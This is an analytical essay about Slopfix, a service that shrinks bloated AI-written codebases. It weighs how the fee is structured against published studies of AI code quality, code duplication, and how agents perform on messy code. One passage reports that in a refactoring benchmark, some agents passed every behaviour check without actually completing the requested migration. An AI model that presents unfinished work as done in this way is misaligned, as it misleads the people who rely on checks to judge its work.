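The two-week warranty makes the team bear some of the cost of careless work. As an invented example, suppose that checking a risky deletion takes four hours, worth $333, and that skipping the check causes a regression half the time. If each regression takes ten hours to repair, the team's expected repair bill is $417, so checking is cheaper. But if people notice only half of those regressions within two weeks, the expected bill falls to $208, and skipping the check becomes cheaper. The warranty's effect therefore depends on how quickly people notice faults.

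Some faults appear soon enough for Slopfix's warranty to cover them. In a newsletter about cleaning up vibe-coded programs, Lee describes an AI deleting a block of code that it wrongly identified as dead. No test fails, and the owner finds out a week later when a user emails.

Estimates of how long bugs last vary widely. *Mining Bug Repositories for Multi-Fault Programs* (2024) found that the average lifespan in collections of bugs from Java and Python projects was usually one to two weeks. Most projects also had at least one bug that lasted more than 100 to 200 days, and the method tends to underestimate lifespans. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a large 2017 study in which the median project had a median lifespan of 438 days for security bugs, and even longer for other bugs. None of these figures is specific to regressions caused by cleanups, and they measure the time until somebody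 fixes a bug, which may be long after somebody notices it. Still, if regressions last as long as the bugs in the 2017 study, the client would be responsible for most of the repairs.

The warranty also covers only things that stop working. If the new code does everything the old code did but is harder to change, the team still earns its full fee. A client could test for this by asking a programmer from outside the team to make a small change to both versions and comparing how long each takes.

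### Hourly pay and flat fees

Hourly pay would remove the penalty for checking, since engineers would earn as much for an hour of reading as for an hour of deleting. But it would also give the team no financial reason to hurry. At $83 an hour for each engineer, the client would owe about $10,000 for the week even if the team deleted only 26,000 lines, compared with $4,000 under Slopfix's rule.

A flat fee rewards neither slowness nor reckless deletion, but a team that wants to finish early can do less work. In his lecture, Holmström recommends weak incentives, or none, when an important task is hard to measure. That approach relies on people doing decent work without a bonus, and it is easier to count on a long-term employee for that than three strangers hired for a week.

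A mix of fixed and proportional pay may suit many clients better. If $6,000 were fixed and $4,000 depended on the share of the target met, the team in the large example would earn about 6 cents per deleted line instead of 15, so an engineer would have less to lose by leaving doubtful code alone. The client would carry more of the risk, paying $7,600 even if the team removed only 26,000 lines.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The client could keep paying Slopfix by the deleted line and pay an independent programmer by the hour to review the cuts. Ten hours of review at $83 an hour would add about $830 to the bill.

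## What measurements of real repositories show

Slopfix's business depends on AI-written programs containing enough surplus code to justify paying $10,000 a week to remove it. Nobody appears to have measured how many lines could be removed across a large sample of codebases. But several groups have measured things that should vary with bloat, such as duplication, complexity, and the amount of code developers write per release.

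### Duplication and neglected old code

The most widely quoted figures come from GitClear, which sells software for analysing repositories, and GitKraken, which makes tools for working with them. They studied 623 million code changes made from 2023 to 2026. By their count, a quarter of commits (sets of changes saved to a repository in one step) were AI-assisted. The table gives the main trends, as reported in LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026).

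| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Runs of five or more meaningful lines that repeat | +81% |
| Moved code | Existing lines that a change relocates, as in refactoring | −70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year | −74% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls from new code to other functions | −35% |
| Error masking | Code that suppresses errors | +47% |

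The fall in functional connectivity fits Ma and colleagues' experiment, in which agents called fewer and fewer of the functions already in a project. Error masking includes code that catches an error and continues, and operators that return an empty value when data is missing. Slopfix's engineers have a week to work out which of this error handling has a purpose and which an AI added for convenience. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that maintainers will eventually have to make the same distinction.

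These percentages don't include the starting levels, and an 81% rise from a low level may still be small. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* gives levels from an earlier study of 211 million lines. Duplicated code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025, while moved code fell from 25% to less than 10%. Deleting every duplicate from a program written entirely at the 2025 duplication rate would shrink it by about 18%. The rest of a 65% cut would have to come from dead code, needless checks, and clones too different to be included in this kind of count.

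The share of moved code can fall even if programmers tidy as much as before. Suppose a team changes 100 lines a day, 25 of which are moved. If agents then add 200 new lines a day and the team still moves 25, the share drops from 25% to about 8%. The codebase would still get messier, because the team would be doing the same amount of tidying for three times as much change.

GitClear's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its earlier study found that duplicated blocks became eight times as frequent during 2024, according to press coverage GitClear quotes on its site. If the newer study measured the same thing, an overall rise of 81% would mean that duplication had since fallen by more than three quarters from its peak. Harding doesn't describe any such fall, so the two studies probably counted duplication differently, and quoting either number without its definition would be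 misleading.

A trend over time is also not enough to isolate AI as the cause. Legacy refactoring would fall if GitClear's sample came to include more young projects, which have little year-old code to edit. If the baseline is 2023, it already includes some AI use, since GitHub had released its Copilot assistant the year before. Isolating the cause requires a comparison group or a controlled experiment such as SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own code.

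In January 2026, GitClear reported that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, and 9 times as much churn, meaning code that somebody soon rewrites or deletes. But it attributed part of the productivity gap to strong programmers having taken up the tools early, so comparing users with non-users is not enough to isolate the effect of AI.

GitClear has a commercial reason to publicise declining code quality, since its product includes a "Tech Debt Inspector". Still, Harding volunteered that some trends are flattening, and called it encouraging that duplication "didn't increase as much" as before. DX, which also sells measurement of software teams, compared the first and second quarters of 2026 across more than 500 companies. Its score for how easily people can understand and modify their code rose by 3.8%, but its score for confidence that changes won't break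 anything fell by 6.1%.

### How much of the world's code this concerns

Software Improvement Group's (SIG) *State of Software 2026* (2026) puts the AI-written share of enterprise code in production at 1.9%. SIG sells code analysis and has a benchmark of more than 30,000 systems.

SIG's 1.9% and GitClear's quarter of commits can both be right, because SIG counts all existing code and GitClear counts recent changes. Suppose a bank has 10 million lines of code and adds 500,000 a year. If AI writes 15% of the new lines in one year and 25% in the next, it has written 200,000 lines out of 11 million, or 1.8%. AI's share of new code may already be much higher than in this example. DX's *AI in engineering* reports that AI-authored code made up more than half of merged code in the second quarter of 2026.

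SIG identifies AI-written code by its style, using more than 90 features such as line length and indentation. It warns that 1.9% is probably too low because the detector handles only Java, C# and Python. The figure could also be too high. SIG says the detector is over 95% accurate, but nearly all code is human-written, so mislabelling even 1% of that code as AI-written would account for about half of the 1.9%, unless SIG corrects for such errors.

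SIG found that AI-generated code was less maintainable than human-written code across a large set of Java systems. Some AI-generated code scored well, but less often as systems grew. SIG also scored three well-known AI-built programs. FastRender, a browser engine, and Claude's C Compiler, both written entirely by agents, scored about as badly as legacy systems. OpenClaw, whose core engineers gave the warning about "vibe slop", scored much better. SIG credits the people who stayed involved in its development, though three programs are too few to establish the reason.

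Bad code was common before agents arrived. SIG rates 86% of the code it examines below its recommended level of maintainability, and estimates that humans wrote almost all of that code. A consultancy that cleaned up only AI-written code would miss most of the code that falls below that level.

SIG's most alarming finding is that AI-generated code has about twice as many security violations as human-written code. This comes from an experiment in which SIG had four language models generate 16 projects from architectural plans, not from real systems, though SIG presents it alongside a benchmark of 400 billion lines. SIG acknowledges that so few projects may not be representative. The result also has little bearing on Slopfix, since merging duplicate code does not add a missing password check.

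SIG cites a more relevant figure from a Stanford analysis, in which teams working on codebases of about 10,000 lines gained roughly 60% in productivity from AI, but the gain had collapsed by 100,000 lines. The program in Slopfix's example has 100,000 lines, so the figure seems to support cutting it to 35,000. However, large programs also tend to be older and to have more special cases, most of which would remain after the cut.

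### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of the code editor Cursor and its built-in agent, came closer to isolating the effect of AI. Some projects keep a file of instructions for Cursor in their repository, and the researchers dated adoption from the file's first appearance. They found 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Each had at least ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), a threshold that filters out most toy projects.

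The researchers compared the adopters with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor. They used a statistical model to estimate each project's chance of adopting Cursor from its age and recent activity, including its users, issues and proposed changes. They then matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had similar chances and used the same programming language, though many adopters shared a match.

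From the non-adopters and the adopters' own earlier months, He and colleagues predicted how each adopter would have developed without Cursor. The estimated effect is the difference between what happened and that prediction:

effect = log(actual value) − log(predicted value)

They averaged these differences and converted the average to a percentage using 100 × (e^effect − 1). The average effect on complexity was 0.348, which is a 41.6% increase.

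| Outcome | Average change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings from a code checker | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of lines duplicated | +7.0% | No |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as predicted. This extra speed was gone after two months, but the warnings and the complexity remained. Some developers may have stopped using Cursor, and an instruction file doesn't show whether anyone still uses it. However, the rise in complexity was larger in projects where the people who edited that file made most of the commits, which suggests that Cursor was responsible.

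The complexity score adds up the branches, loops and nesting that make code hard to follow across the whole codebase, so a program that doubles in size scores about twice as high even if each function is as clear as before. When He and colleagues used a second model to account for growth in size, the increase in complexity shrank to 9% and the increase in warnings disappeared. (Their discussion also mentions 25%, which matches neither result.) So most of the added complexity came from having more code. This doesn't show that the code was surplus, because new features need code too.

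The second model is also relevant to whether a cleanup is worthwhile, because it relates a project's complexity to the number of lines its developers add in the following month. The exponent is −0.718, so if nothing else changes, doubling complexity multiplies the lines added by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a fall of 39%. Halving complexity multiplies them by 2^0.718, a gain of 64.5%. The paper gives 64.5% as the loss from doubling, which appears to be an error.

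The 64.5% gain assumes that the codebase stays the same size. In the same model, larger codebases gain more lines, with an exponent of 0.869. Halving both size and complexity, as a cleanup might, would therefore multiply speed by 2^(0.718 − 0.869), or 0.90, so the model predicts a 10% slowdown. This is not a good reason to avoid a cleanup, because the model measures speed in lines added. By that measure, a developer who calls an existing date formatter looks slower than one who writes a new one.

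The small, uncertain rise in duplication contrasts with GitClear's 81%. The checker generally ignores copies shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens, while GitClear counts runs of five lines. The checker also measures the whole codebase, so older code dilutes any duplication Cursor added. Many of the non-adopters probably used other AI tools. If those tools caused as much duplication as Cursor did, duplication could rise in both groups and the comparison would show no difference.

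The data end in August 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. The results are therefore a better guide to older code that may now need cleanup than to the code agents write today.

### More code, and how much more software

Some of the strongest evidence that AI can speed up programming without obvious damage comes from a business software company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double the number of pull requests they merged, using AI. (A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.)

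They reached that goal ten months later, in April 2026, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. After comparing each developer before and after taking up AI, and allowing for changes that affected everyone, He et al. attribute a gain of about 46% to the tools. If AI also caused those company-wide changes, it could account for the whole doubling. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

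The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These findings count against the view that AI-written code is mostly broken. They are weak evidence about bloat, because programmers undo changes that cause trouble, and redundant code such as a second date formatter can work correctly. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss maintainability.

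Other figures from the same company are less reassuring. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers are the people most likely to notice that a function already exists. Meanwhile, the codebase grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million. The company built new products in that time, so we can't tell from the growth alone how much of the code the company needed.

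AI also helped much less in older repositories. Developers who adopted it produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in those created earlier, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The oldest part of the codebase dates from 2012. If the condition of that code limits the agents, people caused the problem, and cleaning it up might be worth more than cleaning up anything AI wrote.

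The gap between code and finished software is wider in a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). It combines public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. The study matches each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

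| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a numbered version of a program, packaged for people to use. Dividing the first row by the last shows that developers with AI wrote about 13 times as many lines per release. Bloated code from agents could explain this, but each release may also contain more features, and many of the lines may belong to experiments that never shipped.

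Demirer and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people have become the bottleneck. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to ship and prepare the release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. At that level, even unlimited free code would increase the number of releases by only a limited amount. If they are right, removing surplus code would help mainly by giving people less to review.

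They also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not, and a growing share never attract even a modest number of users. The owner of an app without users has little reason to spend $10,000 on shrinking its code, however bloated it is.

### What would establish the need

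This research barely covers Slopfix's most likely clients, who own private programs that agents wrote and nobody read. SIG studies large enterprises, the Cursor projects had drawn at least some interest on GitHub, and the 802 developers worked for a company with professional reviewers. Vibe-coded programs may well be more bloated than the code in these studies, but the published averages can't show by how much.

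Measuring bloat directly would require a random sample of such programs. Engineers could write characterisation tests for each one, shrink it as far as the tests allow, and record how many lines remain. Slopfix's free analysis already gives a rough estimate of how much code each applicant could remove. If Slopfix published those estimates without names, including the ones for jobs it refused, they would be more informative than a single invented example, though they would cover only people who suspected a problem.

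It is harder to establish whether a smaller codebase is worth the fee, but researchers could test this with the design of the Cursor study. They could match programs that were cleaned up with similar programs that were not, then compare how long the next ten changes took and how many faults users reported over six months. They would also have to match programs by how much trouble each was in beforehand, because owners tend to order a cleanup when things are going unusually badly, and some of those programs would have improved anyway.

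## Experiments on how AI-written code ages

Data from real repositories mixes the work of agents with that of the people around them. An experiment can separate the two by giving an agent an empty folder and a series of requests, and measuring the code after each one. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues published *SlopCodeBench*, a test of this kind, in March 2026 and later revised it. The revised version has 36 programming problems with a total of 196 checkpoints, and they ran 15 models on it.

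At a problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a written specification. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and its existing code, but no record of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its earlier design from the code, as it would if someone reopened a project the next day. The specifications describe only which commands or requests the program accepts and what it should return. The agent decides how to organise the code, and it never sees the tests. All the programs are in Python.

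In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version only has to find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files. The second adds two more programming languages. The third must match the structure of code, so that a pattern such as `print($X)` finds every print command and captures what it prints. The fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it for the second version and again for the fifth, while one that kept the language-specific parts separate can mostly just add to them.

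### Verbosity and structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, cloned or both ÷ all lines

A program flags the wasteful lines by comparing the code's syntax trees with 137 patterns. Structural erosion is about control flow, and measures how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function first gets a "mass":

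mass = complexity × √(lines in the function)

Complexity here is cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions in the function plus one. Erosion is then a share of the total mass:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 30, and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 300 and each small one has a mass of 12, so erosion is 300 ÷ 420, or 0.71. Splitting the large function into simple ones would reduce erosion to zero without shortening the program, so Slopfix would earn nothing for it.

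The code-search tool shows how erosion happens. In one solution, a single function handled exact text, text patterns and structural patterns in a chain of branches, followed by loops for features added later. By the fifth checkpoint, the function had 117 lines and contained most of the tool's decision points.

### What happened over the checkpoints

Verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs and erosion in 77%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Cloned code nearly doubled, but the density of other wasteful patterns, such as the needless checks and throwaway variables that agents wrote from the start, hardly changed. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski also says that agents copy and paste when they should refactor, and end up with enormous functions.

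In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line program for managing computing resources. The first version used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the model had replaced the library with a hand-written loop containing two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. The main function had grown from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. Slopfix does the reverse when it replaces hand-written code with libraries, and an engineer could probably undo the model's change in an hour.

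No model got through a whole problem without failing a test. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is severe because the tests include all earlier features, so one old mistake can fail every later checkpoint. On the core tests alone, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 67.3%. (The paper's text attributes that score to Opus 4.5, but its table lists 57.7% for that model.) The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the beginning of a problem to the end.

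For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The latest versions averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion. The agents' programs averaged 0.44 and 0.68, or 2.3 and 2.0 times as high. The repositories' polish doesn't explain the gap, since those with fewer than 100 stars scored about the same as famous ones.

The verbosity gap may still be exaggerated. Orlanski and colleagues designed their patterns to catch the wasteful code that agents write, so the patterns could more easily miss human programmers' bad habits. A high score also isn't always a sign of neglect. Hugging Face's transformers library scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it has a separate implementation for each family of AI models.

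Per step, verbosity rose 6.6 times as fast in the agents' code as in the human repositories, and erosion rose 5.0 times as fast. These two figures deserve less weight because a step means something very different in each group. An agent's step is a complete new feature in a small program, while a human repository's step is the interval between two sampled commits. The human program may have a million lines, so even a month of bad code barely changes its average. The direction of change was more similar, with 68% of the human repositories with enough history also becoming more verbose.

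Orlanski and colleagues also tested prompts asking for better code, the closest thing so far to a test of the instructions Slopfix leaves in CLAUDE.md. One prompt listed habits to avoid, such as abnormal defensive checks, trivial wrappers and deep nesting. With it, GPT 5.5's average verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. A second prompt, which told the agent to plan before coding, helped less.

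The instructions made the code better at the start but generally didn't slow its decline, which stayed at about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. At that rate, an 11-point improvement is lost after eight or nine more features, though a program written without the instructions would be even worse by then. GPT 5.4 was an exception, as its code improved over time with the list of habits. The instructions also raised costs by 12% on average, and the share of checkpoints passed in full fell by 2.4 points with the list of habits. Nobody has run the same experiment with checks that block bad code.

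### Newer models

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the research, publishes later results on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. The table compares some of these with the results for GPT 5.5 and the human repositories.

| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints passed in full | Verbosity | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.32 | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.23 | 0.70 | $1.33 |
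| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.16 | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.35 | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.24 | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.24 | 0.47 | $7.91 |
| Human repositories | – | 0.19 | 0.34 | – |

At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average human repository, but its erosion is still well above the human level. Astra also passes only three more checkpoints in full than GPT 5.5 did. Both Astra and Opus 5.5 write tidier code at the higher setting, but that setting costs three to four times as much, so how bloated a program is depends partly on what its owner was willing to pay.

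Some of the improvement may come from prompts. The leaderboard includes the earlier runs with quality instructions but doesn't label them, so a reader can't tell which newer models were given similar instructions. As of late November 2026, it also had no entries for GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. Still, if verbosity keeps falling, the bloat worth removing will increasingly be in code that older models wrote.

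### Could such a program shrink by 65%?

Slopfix's example target is a cut from 100,000 lines to 35,000. The 15 models' average verbosity scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.51, so deleting every flagged line would cut a program by a third to a half. At the overall average of 0.44, a 100,000-line program would still have 56,000 lines, 21,000 more than the target.

Nobody could delete every flagged line, either, because one copy of each clone has to stay and many of the patterns call for rewriting a line, not removing it. For example, one pattern flags `a < b and b < c`, which programmers can shorten to `a < b < c` in Python, but this doesn't reduce the number of lines.

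Orlanski and colleagues give an example of verbose code from the search tool. This is a simplified version with different names:

```
for path, language in files:
    usable = [
        rule for rule in rules
        if language in rule["languages"]
    ]
    if not usable:
        continue
    text = read(path)
    found = search(text, usable, language)
    if not found:
        continue
    results.extend(found)
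unique = remove_duplicates(results)
return unique
```

They object to building the list by hand instead of using Python's `filter` command, to both checks for empty lists, and to variables that the code uses only once. Their objections cover about 11 of the 14 lines. A careful cleanup removes five:

```
for path, language in files:
    usable = [
        rule for rule in rules
        if language in rule["languages"]
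    ]
    if not usable:
        continue
    results.extend(search(read(path), usable, language))
return remove_duplicates(results)
```

The check on `found` can go because adding an empty list to the results does nothing. The check on `usable` is worth keeping because it stops the program from opening files that no rule applies to. Switching to `filter` would disable that check without an error, because Python treats a filter as non-empty even when nothing passes through it. The tool would return the same matches but read every file in the project.

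This cleanup cuts the example by 36%. For a rough estimate for a whole program, suppose 10,000 of the 44,000 flagged lines are clones, a share typical of those Snorkel AI lists for the original models. If the clones come in pairs, merging them removes 5,000 lines. If the other 34,000 lines shrink by 36%, that removes about 12,000 more. The total cut is about 17,000 lines, or 17% of the program.

A more generous estimate is based on the assumption that the flagged lines can be deleted. Deleting enough of them to reduce their share from 44% to 19%, the level in human code, would leave about 69,000 lines, a cut of 31%. That is close to the 31.7% by which Saplin shrank the media player, and to the first 30% that Slopfix's founder considers easy.

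A 65% cut would therefore need either a lot of waste that the benchmark doesn't flag, such as dead code, or an unusually bad codebase. With a standard deviation of 0.18, about one checkpoint in eight would score above 0.65 if the scores followed a bell curve.

A real product probably contains more waste than these small programs. Each benchmark program went through at most eight requests, all carefully written in advance. The owner of a vibe-coded product may make hundreds of requests over several months, change direction twice, and never ask the agent to remove the features that didn't work out. Most of the benchmark programs also have no user interface, where a web application can accumulate many slightly different buttons and forms.

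The agents' verbosity rose by about 0.014 per checkpoint. At that rate, a program of average verbosity would reach 0.65 after another 15 checkpoints, but nobody knows whether the rise would continue for that long. Some owners notice messy code and ask the agent to clean it up, which nobody did in the benchmark.

### Programmers who inherit AI-assisted code

Removing bloat is worth $10,000 only if the bloat causes the owner problems. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to change. The study had 151 participants, nearly all professional programmers. About half added a feature to a recipe-finding web application, with or without AI as they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the others one of the resulting programs to extend without AI.

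The people who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who inherited ordinary code took 173. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easily people can understand code. CodeScene, where Borg works, developed the score and sells software that calculates it.

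The experiment was too small to rule out a medium-sized effect. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second stage and got 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also took place in late 2024, when most of its AI users worked with GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT and none handed the whole task to an agent.

More importantly for Slopfix, there was little bloat to find. AI users added a median of 123 lines, compared with 166 for the others. One exception added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large styling library. That program had the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first stage. A score averaged over files can stay high however many files there are, so it can't detect a program that is simply too long. Borg and colleagues leave code bloat to future research.

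Their result is evidence against the idea that AI assistance in itself makes code hard to change, but it is much less relevant to 100,000 lines of code that nobody has read.

### Agents that work on messy code

Most vibe coders will never edit their programs by hand, so it matters more to them whether bloat slows their agents. In SlopCodeBench, the number of lines in a program was the best available predictor of the next checkpoint's cost, with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.17 for erosion and 0.11 for the share of cloned lines. Line count therefore accounts for 25% of the variation in cost, and the other two for 3% or less each. None of the three predicted very well whether the agent would pass the next checkpoint.

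These figures support a service that counts lines, at least when it comes to the cost of running agents. But later checkpoints have longer programs and may also involve harder tasks, so the correlation for line count probably overstates how much length alone adds to that cost.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) is a controlled comparison of how a coding agent performs on clean and messy versions of six codebases. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells a code checker. Agents made three clean codebases messier by copying logic, adding dead code and merging functions, and cleaned up three messy ones by fixing what the checker flagged. Both versions of each codebase behaved the same from the outside. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the clean version and ten times on the messy one, for 660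 runs in total.

The agent completed the tasks equally well in clean and messy code. In clean code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the units by which AI companies charge, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these returns as a sign of uncertainty about the earlier edit.

The clean versions were not consistently shorter. Fixing the three messy codebases removed most of the checker's warnings but made the code 0.5% to 1.8% longer, because splitting a large function into several small ones adds lines. The experiment therefore tested tidiness at roughly constant size, and cutting the code by 65% might save more.

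In another experiment, some models were less likely to break healthier code when they changed it. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked several models to refactor 5,000 short Python programs from coding competitions, then used tests to check whether each program still worked. Half the programs were healthy, with a CodeHealth score of at least 9, and half scored lower. The best of the five medium-sized models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, broke 19% of the healthy programs and 28% of the others. The other four also did significantly better on healthy code.

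The stronger tools showed no clear difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% of the healthy programs and 16% of the rest, and Claude Code broke 4% and 5%. Borg and colleagues ran these tools on only 1,000 programs, so they could have missed a small effect. Claude Code also made cautious changes, often just renaming variables and adjusting the layout. Even so, the most likely explanation is that better agents depend less on the code being healthy, and today's agents are better than any of these. Competition entries of 60 to 120 lines also poorly represent a large product, where the difficulty often lies in how distant parts fit together.

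Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, took 465 agent-written pull requests from real projects. They had four AI reviewers and a fifth agent examine and fix each one, and repeated the process with three different models. Each extra point of CodeHealth went with 3.5% to 6.1% lower token use. At those rates, a typical healthy pull request (9.7) would use 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one (2.8).

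The association disappeared when Gullstrand Heander and colleagues adjusted for file length, and they conclude that unhealthy code costs more largely because it sits in longer files. That agrees with the line counts in SlopCodeBench. Deleting lines may not be necessary, though, since splitting a 3,000-line file into ten shorter ones could also spare an agent from reading all of it.

Savings of this size rarely justify the fee on their own. If a cleanup lowers a client's agent bills by 8%, the client has to spend $125,000 on agents before the savings cover $10,000. At 35%, the best case in the review study, the client still has to spend about $28,600. An owner who pays $200 a month for a coding subscription would need many years to recover the $10,000 this way.

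### Code that no human understands

Some programmers doubt that anyone will need to understand such code. In *The Tower Keeps Rising*, the developer Armin Ronacher observed that agents can keep adding to systems that nobody on the team still understands, because a language model can explain any part on request. Lemmer-Webber (2026) notes in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* that Ronacher deliberately did not judge whether this was good or would last.

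A related view is that code has become so easy to replace that it isn't worth maintaining. Willison quotes the engineer Charity Majors, who wrote that lines of code went from being treasured to being "disposable and regenerable", though her essay calls for more engineering discipline. If a better model can rewrite the whole program next year, paying to tidy the current version looks wasteful.

Regenerating a program requires a full description of what it does, and a vibe-coded product seldom has one. Its special cases exist only in the code, so the owner would first need an inventory like Slopfix's. Even a complete description doesn't guarantee that the new program will work. At the first checkpoint of SlopCodeBench, where agents had a written specification and no old code to work around, they passed the core tests only about 65% of the time.

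Lemmer-Webber's reply to Ronacher is mainly about review. She argues that programmers begin by checking everything an agent writes, but gradually stop because checking is so much slower than generating. To show how slow checking is, she describes an experiment by Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner, who hid three bugs in a 100-line section of a voting machine program and told expert reviewers where to look. In about 20 combined hours, the reviewers found two of the three bugs.

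At that rate, reviewing 100,000 lines would take 20,000 hours, and 35,000 lines would take 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work for one person. Yee and Wagner chose bugs that an attacker could use, and ordinary reading is much faster. But the example is a problem for Slopfix as well as for Ronacher, because a program that has lost 65% of its lines can still be far too long for its owner to check, and the engineers who learned it during the week have left.

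The experiments so far mostly support Ronacher on the narrow question of whether agents can keep working in messy code. Trivedi and Schmitt's agent completed as many tasks in messy code as in clean code, at a slightly higher cost. But each task was a single change, and Ronacher's claim is about years of changes. In SlopCodeBench, which used longer sequences, the rate at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. Nobody tested agents on the same late requests with a clean codebase, so either the growing mess or the harder requests could explain the drop.

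Lemmer-Webber makes a stronger case about what happens when an agent fails. If only agents understand a program, its owner depends on them to explain the code as well as change it. If an agent misunderstands how refunds work and repeats the error when the owner asks about them, the owner will probably first hear of the problem from a customer.

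## How well AI agents clean up code

Tom's Hardware points out that Slopfix cleans up code with "the same class of agent that produced it in the first place". The obvious objection is that if a model writes messy code, it may well leave another mess when it cleans the code up. The team replies that its engineers, not the agents, decide what to cut.

Some bloat survives because agents adding features are seldom told to remove anything, though the same agents can often remove it when asked. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 40 repair jobs in repositories where obsolete code was causing failures. When told to clean up, the models deleted between 50% and 70% of the obsolete lines on average. Without that instruction, those shares fell by 28 to 37 percentage points.

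Anyone with a coding subscription can ask an AI agent to clean up code, so Slopfix's fee of $10,000 a week only makes sense if its engineers' judgement adds a good deal to what the agents do alone.

### Why cleaning can be easier than writing, and harder

A cleanup starts from a program that already works, so engineers can record its behaviour in characterisation tests and check the new version against them. An agent building a new feature has no finished version to compare with. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) recorded 130,118 checks of existing behaviour from 20 open-source projects in *SWE Refactor Bench*.

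A program nobody has touched passes all such checks. Hong and colleagues asked agents to move whole projects to a different technology, and in 30 of 520 runs the agent passed every check without completing the move. Slopfix's line count covers this gap reasonably well, because it shows whether anyone did the work when the comparison has shown only that the behaviour survived.

An agent can also add a fifteenth date formatter without having seen the other fourteen, but before deleting one it has to know everything that calls it. Searching the code doesn't always reveal this. For example, a shop's program might build the name of its export function by joining `export_` to a file format named in a settings file. A search for `export_csv` would then find no caller, even if customers used the function every day. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) describes a related problem in large repositories, where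 an agent sees only a small part of the code at a time and misses some of the places that need a change.

Cleaning up code is also a vaguer goal for an agent than fixing a failing test, because working code gives no sign that it is surplus.

### What agents change when they refactor

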